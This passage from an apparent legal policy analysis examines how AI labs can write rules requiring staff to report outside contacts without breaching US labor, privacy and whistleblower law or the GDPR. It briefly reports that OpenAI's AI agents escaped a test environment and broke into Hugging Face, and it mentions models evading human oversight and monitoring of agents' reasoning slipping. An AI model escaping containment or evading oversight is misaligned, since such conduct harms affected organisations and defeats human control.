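Their answer is weaker on contacts than on conduct. The ITAR test they offer as a model would single out employees with family in China more often than other employees, so it would have much of the same disparate impact as a nationality trigger. Asking about conduct avoids most of this. The sample rule's item on threats would cover a message about the mother's treatment in Wuhan without requiring anyone to disclose having a mother there. The real drawback is that the lab would not know in advance who is vulnerable. It could partly make up for this by telling all covered staff how such pressure usually begins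 and how the company would help.

### Figures that would show uneven enforcement

A fair rule can still lead to unfair treatment, and a lab can check for this only if it counts what happens after employees report contacts. Someone outside the security team should do the counting, using information about origin that employees provide voluntarily and security officers never see. Ordinary personnel records may not be enough, since a category such as "Asian" groups Indian and Chinese employees together.

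Suppose that 100 of the 400 people in covered roles at the hypothetical lab were born in China, and that each person files an average of two reports a year. All figures in this example are invented.

| One year at the invented lab | Born in China (100 people) | Everyone else (300 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 200 | 600 |
| Reports followed by a security interview | 20 (10%) | 20 (3.3%) |
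| Interviews followed by a suspension of access | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) |
| Reports filed late | 30 | 90 |
| Late reports that led to a warning | 6 (20%) | 3 (3.3%) |

Both groups report at the same rate and are late equally often, but reports from Chinese-born staff are three times as likely to lead to an interview. Those staff may have received more serious approaches, or security officers may have reacted more strongly to the same facts. The lab can test this by removing names and countries from a sample of reports and asking a second officer which ones justify an interview. If the gap disappears, the officers were probably responding to origin. The warnings show a similar pattern, but there are only nine, so someone should read each file before drawing a conclusion.

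A common federal test would miss the problem. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in place since 1978, treat a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. At the invented lab, 90 percent of reports from Chinese-born staff and about 97 percent of those from other staff lead to no interview. The first rate is about 93 percent of the second, well above the four-fifths threshold. The lab should instead compare how often each group is interviewed, suspended or warned.

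The EEOC may soon withdraw the guidelines. It has sent the proposed withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* reports that it also wants to drop the related record-keeping rules. A lab would still have reason to keep its figures, though some lawyers may advise it to stop because an employee could use them against it. If it stopped, the employee's lawyers could still demand the underlying reports and warnings in a lawsuit and calculate the same percentages, and by then the lab would have lost its chance to correct any disparity.

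The audit should also check the list of covered roles. If a quarter of the people who can read the model weights were born in China, but two-thirds of the people managers added to the list at their own discretion were born there, the lab should ask the managers for their reasons. It should remove anyone whose access doesn't justify being on the list, and add any colleagues with the same access whom the managers left out.

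## Checking the rule against US labor and privacy law

A contact-reporting rule that treats every nationality alike can still require employees to disclose too much about their private lives. Separate laws limit what a lab can require, each protecting one part of private life, such as talks with a union, political activity or messages on a personal phone. No known court ruling addresses a contact-reporting duty at a private technology company, so a lab has to reason from rulings about other workplace rules.

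### Whom section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to organize, bargain collectively and act together for "mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, notes in *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* that employees have this right "with or without a union". The right therefore applies at labs where nobody has tried to organize, as well as at Google, where some staff belong to the Alphabet Workers Union.

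Most researchers and engineers count as employees under the National Labor Relations Act, including those on work visas. The act excludes independent contractors, as well as supervisors, who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who set company policy. The act would normally exclude a research director but would probably cover a senior scientist who only advises junior colleagues. Access to trade secrets doesn't affect coverage, so an engineer who can copy the model weights has the same right to discuss pay as any other covered employee.

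The law protects some conversations with outsiders too. In *Honeywell International, Inc. and Stephen Ferguson* (Key, 2026), an administrative law judge at the Board noted that employees may talk to a wide range of third parties about a labor dispute, unless what they say is disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue. For example, an engineer might tell a reporter about unpaid on-call shifts, or compare working hours with friends at another lab so that both groups can ask for better hours. Section 7 doesn't cover purely personal complaints or give anyone a right to hand over a training method.

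Requiring employees to report such conversations can do harm even if the rule forbids none of them. Organizers usually want to talk to staff before management finds out, and few engineers would agree to meet one if they had to tell the security team within three days. The security team's follow-up questions can also break the law, because the Board treats coercive questioning about union activity as a violation. A security officer who asks who else came to a dinner may be asking for a list of union supporters.

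The sample rule on suspicious approaches has this problem in two places. It makes employees report anyone who asks for unpublished information about the company's staff, which would include an organizer asking for coworkers' names. It also makes them report anyone who asks them to hide a contact from the company, as an organizer may well do.

### The Stericycle test

*Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (McFerran, Kaplan and colleagues, August 2023) set out the Board's current test for workplace rules, with Kaplan dissenting. The test applies to rules that don't mention protected activity but might discourage it.

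The Board's general counsel, who acts as prosecutor, must first show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their section 7 rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of acting together with colleagues. If that employee could reasonably read it as a threat, the rule is presumed unlawful, even if a harmless reading is just as reasonable. The employer's intent is irrelevant. The employer can rebut that presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not.

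A lab could easily prove that it has a real interest in stopping espionage, but it would have more trouble proving that employees need to report every outsider who asks about the company, rather than only those seeking technical secrets.

The NLRB's *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* quotes the company's conflict-of-interest rule, which covered any activity that "adversely reflects upon the integrity of the Company or its management". An employee could take that to include publicly criticizing her boss. The Board sent the case back to the judge to apply the new test, so the decision doesn't settle whether the wording was lawful.

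The Honeywell case is more useful for drafting a lab's rule. Honeywell made new employees sign a confidentiality agreement that covered trade secrets, inventions, "knowledge, data, information" and the "identities and competencies" of its employees. A human resources director testified that the company kept its employees' abilities confidential so that competitors would not hire them away. Any AI lab would share that worry. Key found that an employee could read the broad terms as a ban on discussing wages with a union, and the reference to identities as a ban on giving coworkers' names to an organizer. The ruling came on March 10, according to NT Lakis' *NLRB Judge Flags Broad Confidentiality Policy as Unlawful*.

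The complaint also challenged part of Honeywell's severance agreement that resembles a contact-reporting duty. Former employees who accepted severance pay had to promptly tell the company about any third party, other than a government body, who asked them for information related to a legal claim against Honeywell. Before answering, they had to review the request with a company representative, and they had to let a representative attend the conversation. A lab's reporting duty would bind current staff, who risk their jobs if they refuse, and would not be limited to legal claims.

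### Whether the test still stands

Stericycle was still the governing test in late 2026, though the Board may soon overturn it. In an August memorandum, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, the Board's general counsel (Carey, 2026) listed Stericycle among the precedents she wants reversed and said she is arguing for this in Honeywell. She told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime.

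General Counsel Carey now has a sympathetic Board. According to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), overturning a precedent traditionally takes three votes, and the Senate's confirmation of James Macy in August gave Republicans a three-to-one majority. On September 23 the new majority overturned its first precedent, in a case about discipline for abusive behavior during protected activity. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) called the reversal "likely not the last". By the start of December, there was no report that the Board had overturned Stericycle.

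Enforcement has already eased. Under 2026 guidance, regional offices may dismiss charges that challenge only the existence of a rule if the parties don't settle, according to Proskauer's *No Harm, No Foul*. This matters more than a change of policy at the EEOC because an employee can't take a section 7 claim to court on her own, so the case ends if the general counsel declines to prosecute.

A contact-reporting rule would be easier to defend if the Board returned to its previous test, from a 2017 case about Boeing. That test weighs a rule's effect on employees against the employer's reasons and allows the Board to approve whole types of rule in advance. McFerran and colleagues mention bans on outside employment as one type that the Board had exempted from challenge. But a clause that named unions among the reportable contacts would be hard to defend under either test. In 2019, with the Boeing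 test in force, the Board struck down a rule against contacting customers about union issues because it explicitly restricted protected activity. Punishing someone for a protected conversation would also remain unlawful, however well the rule was drafted.

A lab should still write its rule to meet the Stericycle standard. The Board has changed its test for work rules twice since 2017, following changes of president, and a future general counsel could challenge a rule that the current one ignores. The narrower wording also gives up very little security information, since a lab has no counterintelligence reason to know who is discussing overtime.

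### Politics, free time and personal accounts in California

California's Labor Code protects employees' political activity more than federal law does. Section 1101 forbids employers to adopt rules "controlling or directing, or tending to control or direct" employees' political activities or affiliations. In a 1979 case about gay employees of a telephone company, the California Supreme Court interpreted political activity broadly to include campaigning for a group's rights as well as party politics.

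An engineer who volunteers with a Taiwanese independence group or a Palestinian charity might stop going if her lab's security team kept a list of the people she met there. The lab could argue that a disclosure rule controls nothing, because it requires her only to report meetings, not to avoid them. Most of the risk of discouraging political activity comes from the optional clause on private contact with foreign officials, because exiles and campaigners often meet diplomats and politicians. The lab can reduce this risk by exempting political events and routine consular business, such as renewing a passport.

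Another part of the code, section 96(k), lets the state's Labor Commissioner take up claims by employees punished for "lawful conduct occurring during nonworking hours away from the employer's premises". The courts have read it narrowly. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), a court of appeal held that it only helps employees enforce existing rights and gives them no new ones. An engineer who objected to reporting a dinner would therefore need to rely on another law.

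Section 980, on personal social media, is the provision that a security team is most likely to break by accident. Employers may not require, or even request, that an employee disclose a password for a personal account, open the account in the employer's presence, or "divulge any personal social media". The code's definition of social media includes text messages and email. Recruiters for foreign intelligence services often make contact online, so a security officer may well begin by asking the employee for a screenshot.

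An exception allows the employer to request material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of employee misconduct or lawbreaking. This exception fits poorly when an engineer has only received a strange message and reported it, as the rule requires. The lab's form should therefore ask her to describe the message in her own words. She may volunteer a copy, and the section does not stop the lab from checking messages sent to her work address.

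### The constitutional right to privacy

California voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972. Unlike the privacy protections in the US Constitution, this right binds private companies, as the California Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994). In that case, Stanford athletes objected to the college sports association's drug tests, in which a monitor watched them give urine samples.

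The court required a plaintiff to show three things: a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that interest. Even then, the defendant can win by proving that the invasion serves a legitimate competing interest. The plaintiff can answer that the defendant had a workable, less intrusive alternative. The athletes lost, partly because they had advance notice of the tests and college sport already involved close attention to their bodies.

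The court also said that an obvious invasion of a basic personal freedom, such as the freedom to pursue consensual family relationships, needs a compelling reason. A lab would be more likely to need such a reason if it demanded details of an engineer's romance with a foreign citizen than if it asked about a bribe offered by a stranger.

Barbee's case is again the best comparison because it involved a kind of reporting rule. His employer required supervisors to tell management if they wanted a relationship with someone in their area of responsibility, and management could then reassign one of the two. Barbee, a sales manager, was dating a member of his sales force, and the company fired him. The court found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the relationship because the company had told staff about the policy and had good reason to avoid conflicts of interest.

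The case helps a lab somewhat, because it shows that clear notice and a real conflict of interest can defeat a privacy claim even about a romance. But that romance was between two people at the same company, and one had power over the other's career. An engineer's friendship with a Chinese teacher in Oakland has no such connection to her job. A court might well find that she reasonably expected privacy in that friendship, and she could point to a rule limited to suspicious approaches as a less intrusive alternative.

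### Rights over the reports themselves

The California Consumer Privacy Act also applies to the reports a lab collects. Since January 2023, it has fully covered employees' information at for-profit companies above a revenue threshold that the big labs easily exceed. Before collecting a report, the lab must tell employees what kinds of information it will gather, why, and how long it will keep each kind. It may collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

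Employees can ask the lab to show them, correct or delete the information it holds about them. They can also limit some uses of sensitive information, which includes ethnic origin, immigration status, religious beliefs, union membership and the contents of private messages. The act has exceptions for security, so an employee probably can't force the lab to delete records of an open espionage inquiry, but the lab would have a harder time refusing to delete a year-old report of a routine conference dinner.

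The people named in the reports also have rights if they live in California. At the invented lab, the broad nationality trigger would put thousands of outsiders on file each year, far more than the conduct trigger would, and many of them might never learn of it. State regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a written risk assessment for most processing of sensitive information. The assessment would be much simpler for a form with no question about nationality.

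### Off-duty conduct in New York

A lab with staff in New York must also check section 201-d of the state's Labor Law, which forbids employers to dismiss or penalize someone for lawful political activities, lawful recreation or union membership outside working hours. Its definition of political activity is narrower than California's and covers running for office, campaigning for a candidate and certain fundraising. Recreation means unpaid leisure such as sports, games and hobbies. New York courts have generally refused to count dating as recreation, beginning with a 1995 case about two Walmart employees.

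The section makes an exception for activity that creates a "material conflict of interest" related to the employer's trade secrets or other business interests. This helps a lab that disciplines someone for hiding paid work for a competitor. It would help much less if the lab disciplined a programmer for not listing the foreigners in her chess club, because playing chess with them doesn't conflict with the lab's interests. The law restricts punishment, so asking about contacts would probably not violate it until the lab disciplined someone over the answer. Since March 2024, New York has separately restricted employers' access to personal accounts, so a lab can use the same instructions about screenshots in both states.

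### Background reports and the Lyons testimony

Critics of these state laws argue that they protect spies. Tom Lyons, who worked for the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that counters economic espionage, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. His *Written Testimony* (2026) describes a career focused on the capabilities and intentions of foreign adversaries. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) reports that he called for strong foreign-influence background checks for federal contractors.

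Lyons's complaint about California concerns its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. An employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on someone for employment purposes must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written authorization and offer the person a copy. Lyons told the senators that these requirements can prevent foreign-influence checks because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate" (quoted in Khawam and Schnabel).

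He has a point about applicants, because one sent by a foreign service would learn from a copy of the report which of his contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed. But the copy also lets an innocent applicant show that the investigators confused her with another Li Wei, an error that could otherwise end her career without her knowing why. The act also drops the notice and authorization requirements when an employer seeks a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, so it hinders routine screening much more than an investigation of a suspected thief.

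None of this applies to an ordinary contact report, because the act regulates reports by agencies that investigate people for a fee. An engineer who tells her employer that a stranger offered her money is not such an agency, nor is the security officer who records it. A narrow provision covers employers who search court and arrest records themselves, but a description of a conversation is not a public record.

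The act may apply if the lab hires an investigation firm to look into the engineer's finances and friendships after she reports the offer. She has done nothing wrong, so the exception for suspected wrongdoing would be hard to use, and the lab would probably need her written permission. Looking into the stranger is different, because the lab isn't deciding whether to employ him. A lab could have its own staff do the first review, which is also quicker.

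Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the obstacle to vetting. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The first would give employees a decision without the reasons for it. The second would have to override more than this one act, since the consumer privacy act may also give employees access to an assessment that the lab wrote itself. Neither is needed for a rule that has employees report approaches made to them.

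### An overbroad clause and a narrower one

The following invented clause breaks, or comes close to breaking, most of the laws described above:

> Employees must immediately report any contact with a person outside the company who asks about the company, its staff or its work, or who asks to keep a conversation private. Employees must provide copies of all related messages, including those on personal accounts, and may not discuss a report with anyone. The company may use reports for any purpose.

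A narrower version keeps the parts that a security team needs:

> An employee in a covered role must tell the security team within three working days if someone outside the company, without an approved business reason, (1) asks for unpublished technical information about the company's models, training methods or security systems, or for access to its systems or buildings; (2) offers or gives the employee money, travel or a gift worth more than $100 in connection with their work here; or (3) threatens the employee, or someone close to them, to get such information or access. The employee describes the contact in their own words and does not have to provide private messages or give access to a personal account. Employees do not have to report ordinary job offers, political activities, or conversations about pay, hours, staffing or other working conditions, whether with coworkers, a union, a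 reporter or anyone else, even if the other person asks for secrecy. The security team may ask an employee to keep the other person's identity confidential until an inquiry ends. The company uses reports only to protect its secrets, systems and people, and deletes them after two years unless an inquiry is still open.

| Overbroad wording | Change | What the change cures |
|---|---|---|
| "Employees" | Only those in covered roles | Makes it easier to defend the rule as narrowly tailored under Stericycle |
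| "asks about the company, its staff or its work" | Unpublished technical information, or access | An organizer's request for names, or a reporter's question about hours, no longer counts |
| "asks to keep a conversation private" | Deleted as a trigger, with working conditions and politics exempted by name | Section 7, and the political activity laws in both states |
| "copies of all related messages" | A description in the employee's own words | California's section 980 and New York's law on personal accounts |
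| "may not discuss a report with anyone" | A limited request that ends with the inquiry | Employees can compare experiences of the rule and complain about it together |
| "for any purpose" | A stated purpose and a time limit for deletion | The consumer privacy act, and the balancing test in *Hill* |

The list of exempt subjects is long, but it helps employees more than a general promise that "nothing in this policy limits your legal rights." The Board has often found such disclaimers too vague to help an employee who doesn't know what those rights are.

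The narrower clause doesn't require staff to report a request for secrecy alone, though it is a useful warning sign. Foreign recruiters do ask for secrecy, sometimes before they ask for anything else, and a report at that stage would give security more time to respond. The lab can teach staff to recognize these requests and invite them to mention them, without disciplining those who don't. A spy could also pose as a union organizer, but the exemption depends on what people discuss, so staff would still have to report an "organizer" who asked how the company trains its models.

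The clause still needs its separate exception for protected disclosures.

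## Keeping the rule from blocking whistleblowers

A researcher in San Francisco tests whether her lab's new models can evade human oversight. She concludes that the company's published safety report leaves out the worst results, and her manager tells her to drop the matter. She writes to the EU AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. She might instead have called an acquaintance at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, or met a reporter from a German newspaper.

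Suppose an employee complains to a foreign official about missing safety results. If her company requires staff to report all foreign contacts, she has a few days to tell the security team whom she spoke to and what about. Perhaps five people at the company know about the missing results, so her report would reveal who complained. If she doesn't file one, the company can dismiss her for hiding a foreign contact, without mentioning safety. She wouldn't have to report the same complaint if she made it to California's attorney general.

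Basing the reporting requirement on what a contact does doesn't remove the problem for whistleblowers. The clause drafted to satisfy labor law exempts a conversation with a reporter about pay, but employees must still report anyone who asks for unpublished technical information about the models. An official investigating a whistleblower's complaint would ask for that information, so the whistleblower would have to report the official.

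### California's two statutes

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose certain dangers and from adopting a rule that "prevents" them from doing so. Under the text on FindLaw, employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report violations of the act itself, such as a large developer's materially misleading statement about these risks.

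The act's "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not be the same people who hold a lab's covered roles. LawAI thinks the term could cover only part of a safety team, or could extend to everyone in information security, because some thefts of model weights count as critical safety incidents. The wider reading would include the security officers who read contact reports. The act does not protect contractors.

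The state's general whistleblower law covers all employees in all industries. It protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" about what an employee reasonably believes is a breach of state or federal law, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). Neither statute names foreign bodies or the press. The researcher could argue that the AI Office is a government agency and that the misleading safety report broke SB 53, but that argument is untested and relying on it would be risky.

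A duty to report a conversation afterwards would discourage whistleblowers, just as it would discourage talks with union organizers. A court could well treat it as a barrier to whistleblowing, even though it doesn't literally prevent the conversation.

The ban on retaliation gives the employee a stronger argument. Under SB 53, once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. The company would struggle to prove this if it had fired her for not reporting her call to the attorney general.

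The SB 53 section, unlike the general law, has no exemption for policies that keep trade secrets confidential. A lab could argue that its contact rule is exempt under the general law, but not under SB 53. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too little to deter a large developer, although an employee can also sue for damages.

### The SEC's rule and the complaint about OpenAI

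The clearest precedent comes from securities law. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids "any action to impede an individual" from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, and companies can't require employees to notify the company's lawyers first. The rule would cover an engineer who believes her lab misled investors about safety.

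The video game company Activision Blizzard broke this rule through its separation agreements. From 2016 to 2021, they required former employees to tell the company if SEC staff asked them for information, according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023). Activision settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the $35 million also covered a separate charge about how it tracked misconduct complaints. A contact-reporting rule that covered calls from the SEC would require the same notice from a lab's staff.

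In another case, the SEC penalized a company that made departing employees attest that they had filed no complaint with a federal agency. The SEC brings such cases even without evidence that the wording stopped anyone from reporting (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023). Private companies are not exempt (Akerman, *Jingle All the Way to the SEC*). The SEC brought 22 percent fewer enforcement actions in its first full fiscal year under Chairman Paul Atkins, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, though that count covers every kind of case.

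OpenAI has already faced a complaint under this rule. In a letter of July 1, 2024, to the SEC's chair, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* lists four alleged violations:

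- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- secrecy about the agreements themselves
- a waiver of the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers

Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the whistleblowers also alleged that staff had to notify OpenAI of their communications with regulators. If so, OpenAI already had the worst kind of contact-reporting duty, one that covered regulators.

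That spring, OpenAI had said it was dropping non-disparagement terms for departing staff. Senator Grassley wrote to the company about the agreements. No public SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint has turned up, so the allegations remain untested.

### Trade secret immunity and a pending federal bill

Unlike the other laws, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 limits only what the company can sue over, so making someone report the conversation would not breach it. The act gives people, including contractors, immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, so the researcher could be liable if she sent the AI Office details of a secret training method.

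Employers must mention this immunity in any agreement with staff about confidential information. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they later sue. A lab that puts its contact rule in such an agreement should mention the immunity there.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill some of the gaps in federal law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI dangers, violations of federal law or security weaknesses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A complaint like Aschenbrenner's about weak security at OpenAI might qualify if the employee took it to a recipient the act recognizes. The bill is meant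 for reports made within the company or to American authorities, so it would do little for someone who reported to authorities in Brussels or London.

Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5. If this Congress doesn't pass it by early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that voters seem to want action on AI, though it is unclear what Congress will do.

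### The same complaint from Paris

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report to the company, a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office. They can report to an authority without telling the company first. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

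EU countries must penalize anyone who hinders a report, and employees can't sign away their rights through a condition of employment. A duty to tell the company about a conversation with the AI Office would very likely violate these provisions, though the details depend on each country's law.

The entries in the table are estimates of how these laws apply to the researcher in San Francisco and to a colleague who works for the same lab in Paris.

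| Whom the employee tells | Employed in San Francisco | Employed in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC, about misleading investors | Protected | Probably protected, since the rule covers any individual |
| California's attorney general, about a catastrophic risk | Protected if SB 53 counts her as a covered employee | Probably not, without a California contract |
| The EU AI Office, about a breach of the AI Act | Doubtful | Protected |
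| The UK AI Security Institute | Doubtful | Probably not, since it is not an EU authority |
| A German newspaper | Generally not, except about working conditions | Only in the directive's limited circumstances |

A lab that exempted only what the law requires would therefore give the two colleagues different rights when they make the same complaint. It would have to explain to the researcher in San Francisco why she must report a conversation that her colleague in Paris can keep private.

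### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff may distrust even a lawful rule if they think the company punishes people for talking to outsiders. OpenAI gave staff a reason to worry around the start of October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

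OpenAI said on October 1 that the three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Eight days later, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The leaders denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns and said OpenAI doesn't fire anyone for raising them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

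Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. The letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

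OpenAI hasn't published what it found, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute is about how the three handled information, and neither side says anyone failed to report a contact. METR is an American organization that OpenAI had brought in, so most contact rules would have exempted Korbak's conversations as approved business.

However, Wang warned that staff who work closely with outside safety groups could be next. Employees who believe her won't want to give the security team a list of everyone they speak to at these groups. A lab could reduce this fear by writing down, for each approved organization, what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases. It would also help to tell an employee accused of breaking those limits exactly what they shared and when.

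### A draft exemption

The contact rule needs an exemption that covers the fact of the conversation as well as what the employee said. A lab could add this text to its rule:

> An employee never has to tell the company about a communication in which they raise a concern about safety, security or possible lawbreaking, answer questions about it, or seek advice on raising it. This exemption covers communications with (1) any US government body or legislature; (2) any foreign body on the company's published list, which includes the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and every authority to which local law lets staff report; (3) the employee's own lawyer; (4) a journalist; and (5) the company's independent adviser. It applies no matter who started the conversation, and the company will not try to identify those who took part. If someone who claims to be a journalist offers money, makes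 a threat, or asks for access or for technical information unrelated to the concern, the employee must tell the independent adviser, who will not pass on the employee's name. The exemption does not permit anyone to hand over model weights, passwords or technical secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

The exemption lists specific foreign bodies because exempting every government would also exempt contacts with the intelligence services the rule is meant to catch. An officer of China's Ministry of State Security, for example, could say he was worried about AI safety. If the list omits a legitimate agency, an employee can ask the adviser about it.

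US law mostly doesn't require an exemption for conversations with journalists, and some security teams will dislike having one. But the exemption only excuses employees from reporting the conversation. The company can still discipline someone for giving a reporter its training methods, unless a law protects that disclosure.

### When the journalist is a recruiter

A foreign recruiter who knows about the exemption could pose as someone it covers. Suppose a man says he writes for a technology magazine in Singapore. He asks an engineer about safety testing during two calls, then offers her $3,000 on the third for details of a training run. The draft handles this case well, because the offer of money makes the contact reportable to the adviser.

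A fake official is harder to catch. Someone claiming to work for the AI Office might first ask about the missing test results and gradually move on to how the company trained the model. The engineer could honestly believe these questions were part of the inquiry, and the draft doesn't require her to report them. A lab could catch more impostors by requiring employees to report any official who contacts them first, since a whistleblower who calls a published number will reach the real agency. But Activision got into trouble for requiring people to report requests from SEC staff, so a lab can't safely impose that duty for American agencies. It can instead train employees to tell real officials from impostors.

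The easiest safeguard is for the employee to check the person's identity. She can end the call, find the agency's number on its official website and ask whether he works there. This takes a few minutes, and she doesn't have to tell her employer anything. It works less well when the person is a freelance journalist, who may have no newsroom to confirm their identity.

A confidential adviser outside management could help with such cases by checking credentials, telling the employee what a real inquiry would normally ask for, and warning all staff about a known impostor without revealing who reported him. If several labs shared an adviser, a recruiter who tried the same story at two of them would be easier to spot. The adviser shouldn't be the company's own lawyer, because that lawyer's duty is to the company. LawAI makes the same point about internal whistleblower channels. The lab could pay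 for an outside lawyer who represents the employee, but employees should be free to contact an authority without consulting one.

This need not take much time. At the hypothetical lab, the conduct trigger produces 800 reports a year from covered roles. If one in 40 involved someone claiming to be a journalist or official, the adviser would have 20 cases a year, which would take 60 hours at three hours each.

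A lab could also use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have. Those companies already have one, and it sends monthly updates to the person who reports a concern. But the law doesn't require the channel to take reports about impostors, and LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who used it. The employee could instead call the FBI, which has more experience with foreign recruiters, but a researcher on a visa may be reluctant to call.

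A disloyal employee might also abuse the exemption by claiming he thought his handler was a journalist. He would probably not have reported the handler under any rule, so the lab loses little information by allowing the exemption. The exemption could make it harder to punish him for not reporting the contact, but the lab could still dismiss him for copying files or taking money.

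## Applying the rule to staff in Europe

A lab in the United States can usually collect a contact report unless some law forbids it. In the European Union, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires the lab to have a legal ground before it records anyone's name, including that of a stranger who approached an engineer. The GDPR covers offices in Paris, Dublin and Munich. Offices in London and Zurich need separate checks because Britain and Switzerland have their own laws.

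### Purpose and legal basis

A company's data protection officer, who advises it on the GDPR, would first ask what the reports are for. "Detecting attempts to obtain unpublished technical information" is a better answer than "security", which is too vague to help the company decide whether each question on the form is needed. The more specific purpose would also stop managers from using the reports in a performance review.

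The company may then collect only what this purpose requires. The EU's Court of Justice explained the test in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian law made heads of publicly funded bodies declare their private interests, and the country's ethics commission put most of each declaration online. The court held that such a measure is necessary only if less intrusive means could not reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. The commission had argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself, but the court replied that a lack of resources can't justify interfering with fundamental rights. Having too small a security team would be a similarly weak excuse for a lab to circulate reports widely.

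Employees' consent is a poor legal basis because it is valid only if they can refuse without being penalized, and an engineer who faces discipline for not reporting cannot. She could also withdraw her consent later, and the person she reports has not consented at all. A legal obligation would be a better basis, but it must come from EU law or the law of an EU country, so a condition that the US government attached to an export license would not count.

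That leaves the company's legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the rights of the people in the reports. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate interest, and reports can reveal bribe offers that access logs can't. In weighing the two sides, the CJEU considers how important a person's duties are, how sensitive the information is and how many people can see it. These factors favor limiting the rule to covered roles, letting few people read the reports and not asking about partners.

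A duty to list every foreign friend would probably fail in court. The lab could fairly argue that the list is necessary because requiring reports only of suspicious conduct would miss patient recruiters. But nearly everyone on the list would be innocent, which would count heavily against the lab when the court weighed the two sides.

### What a partner's name reveals

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of information, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership, health and sexual orientation. A company needs a specific exception to process this information, and a legitimate interest is not enough.

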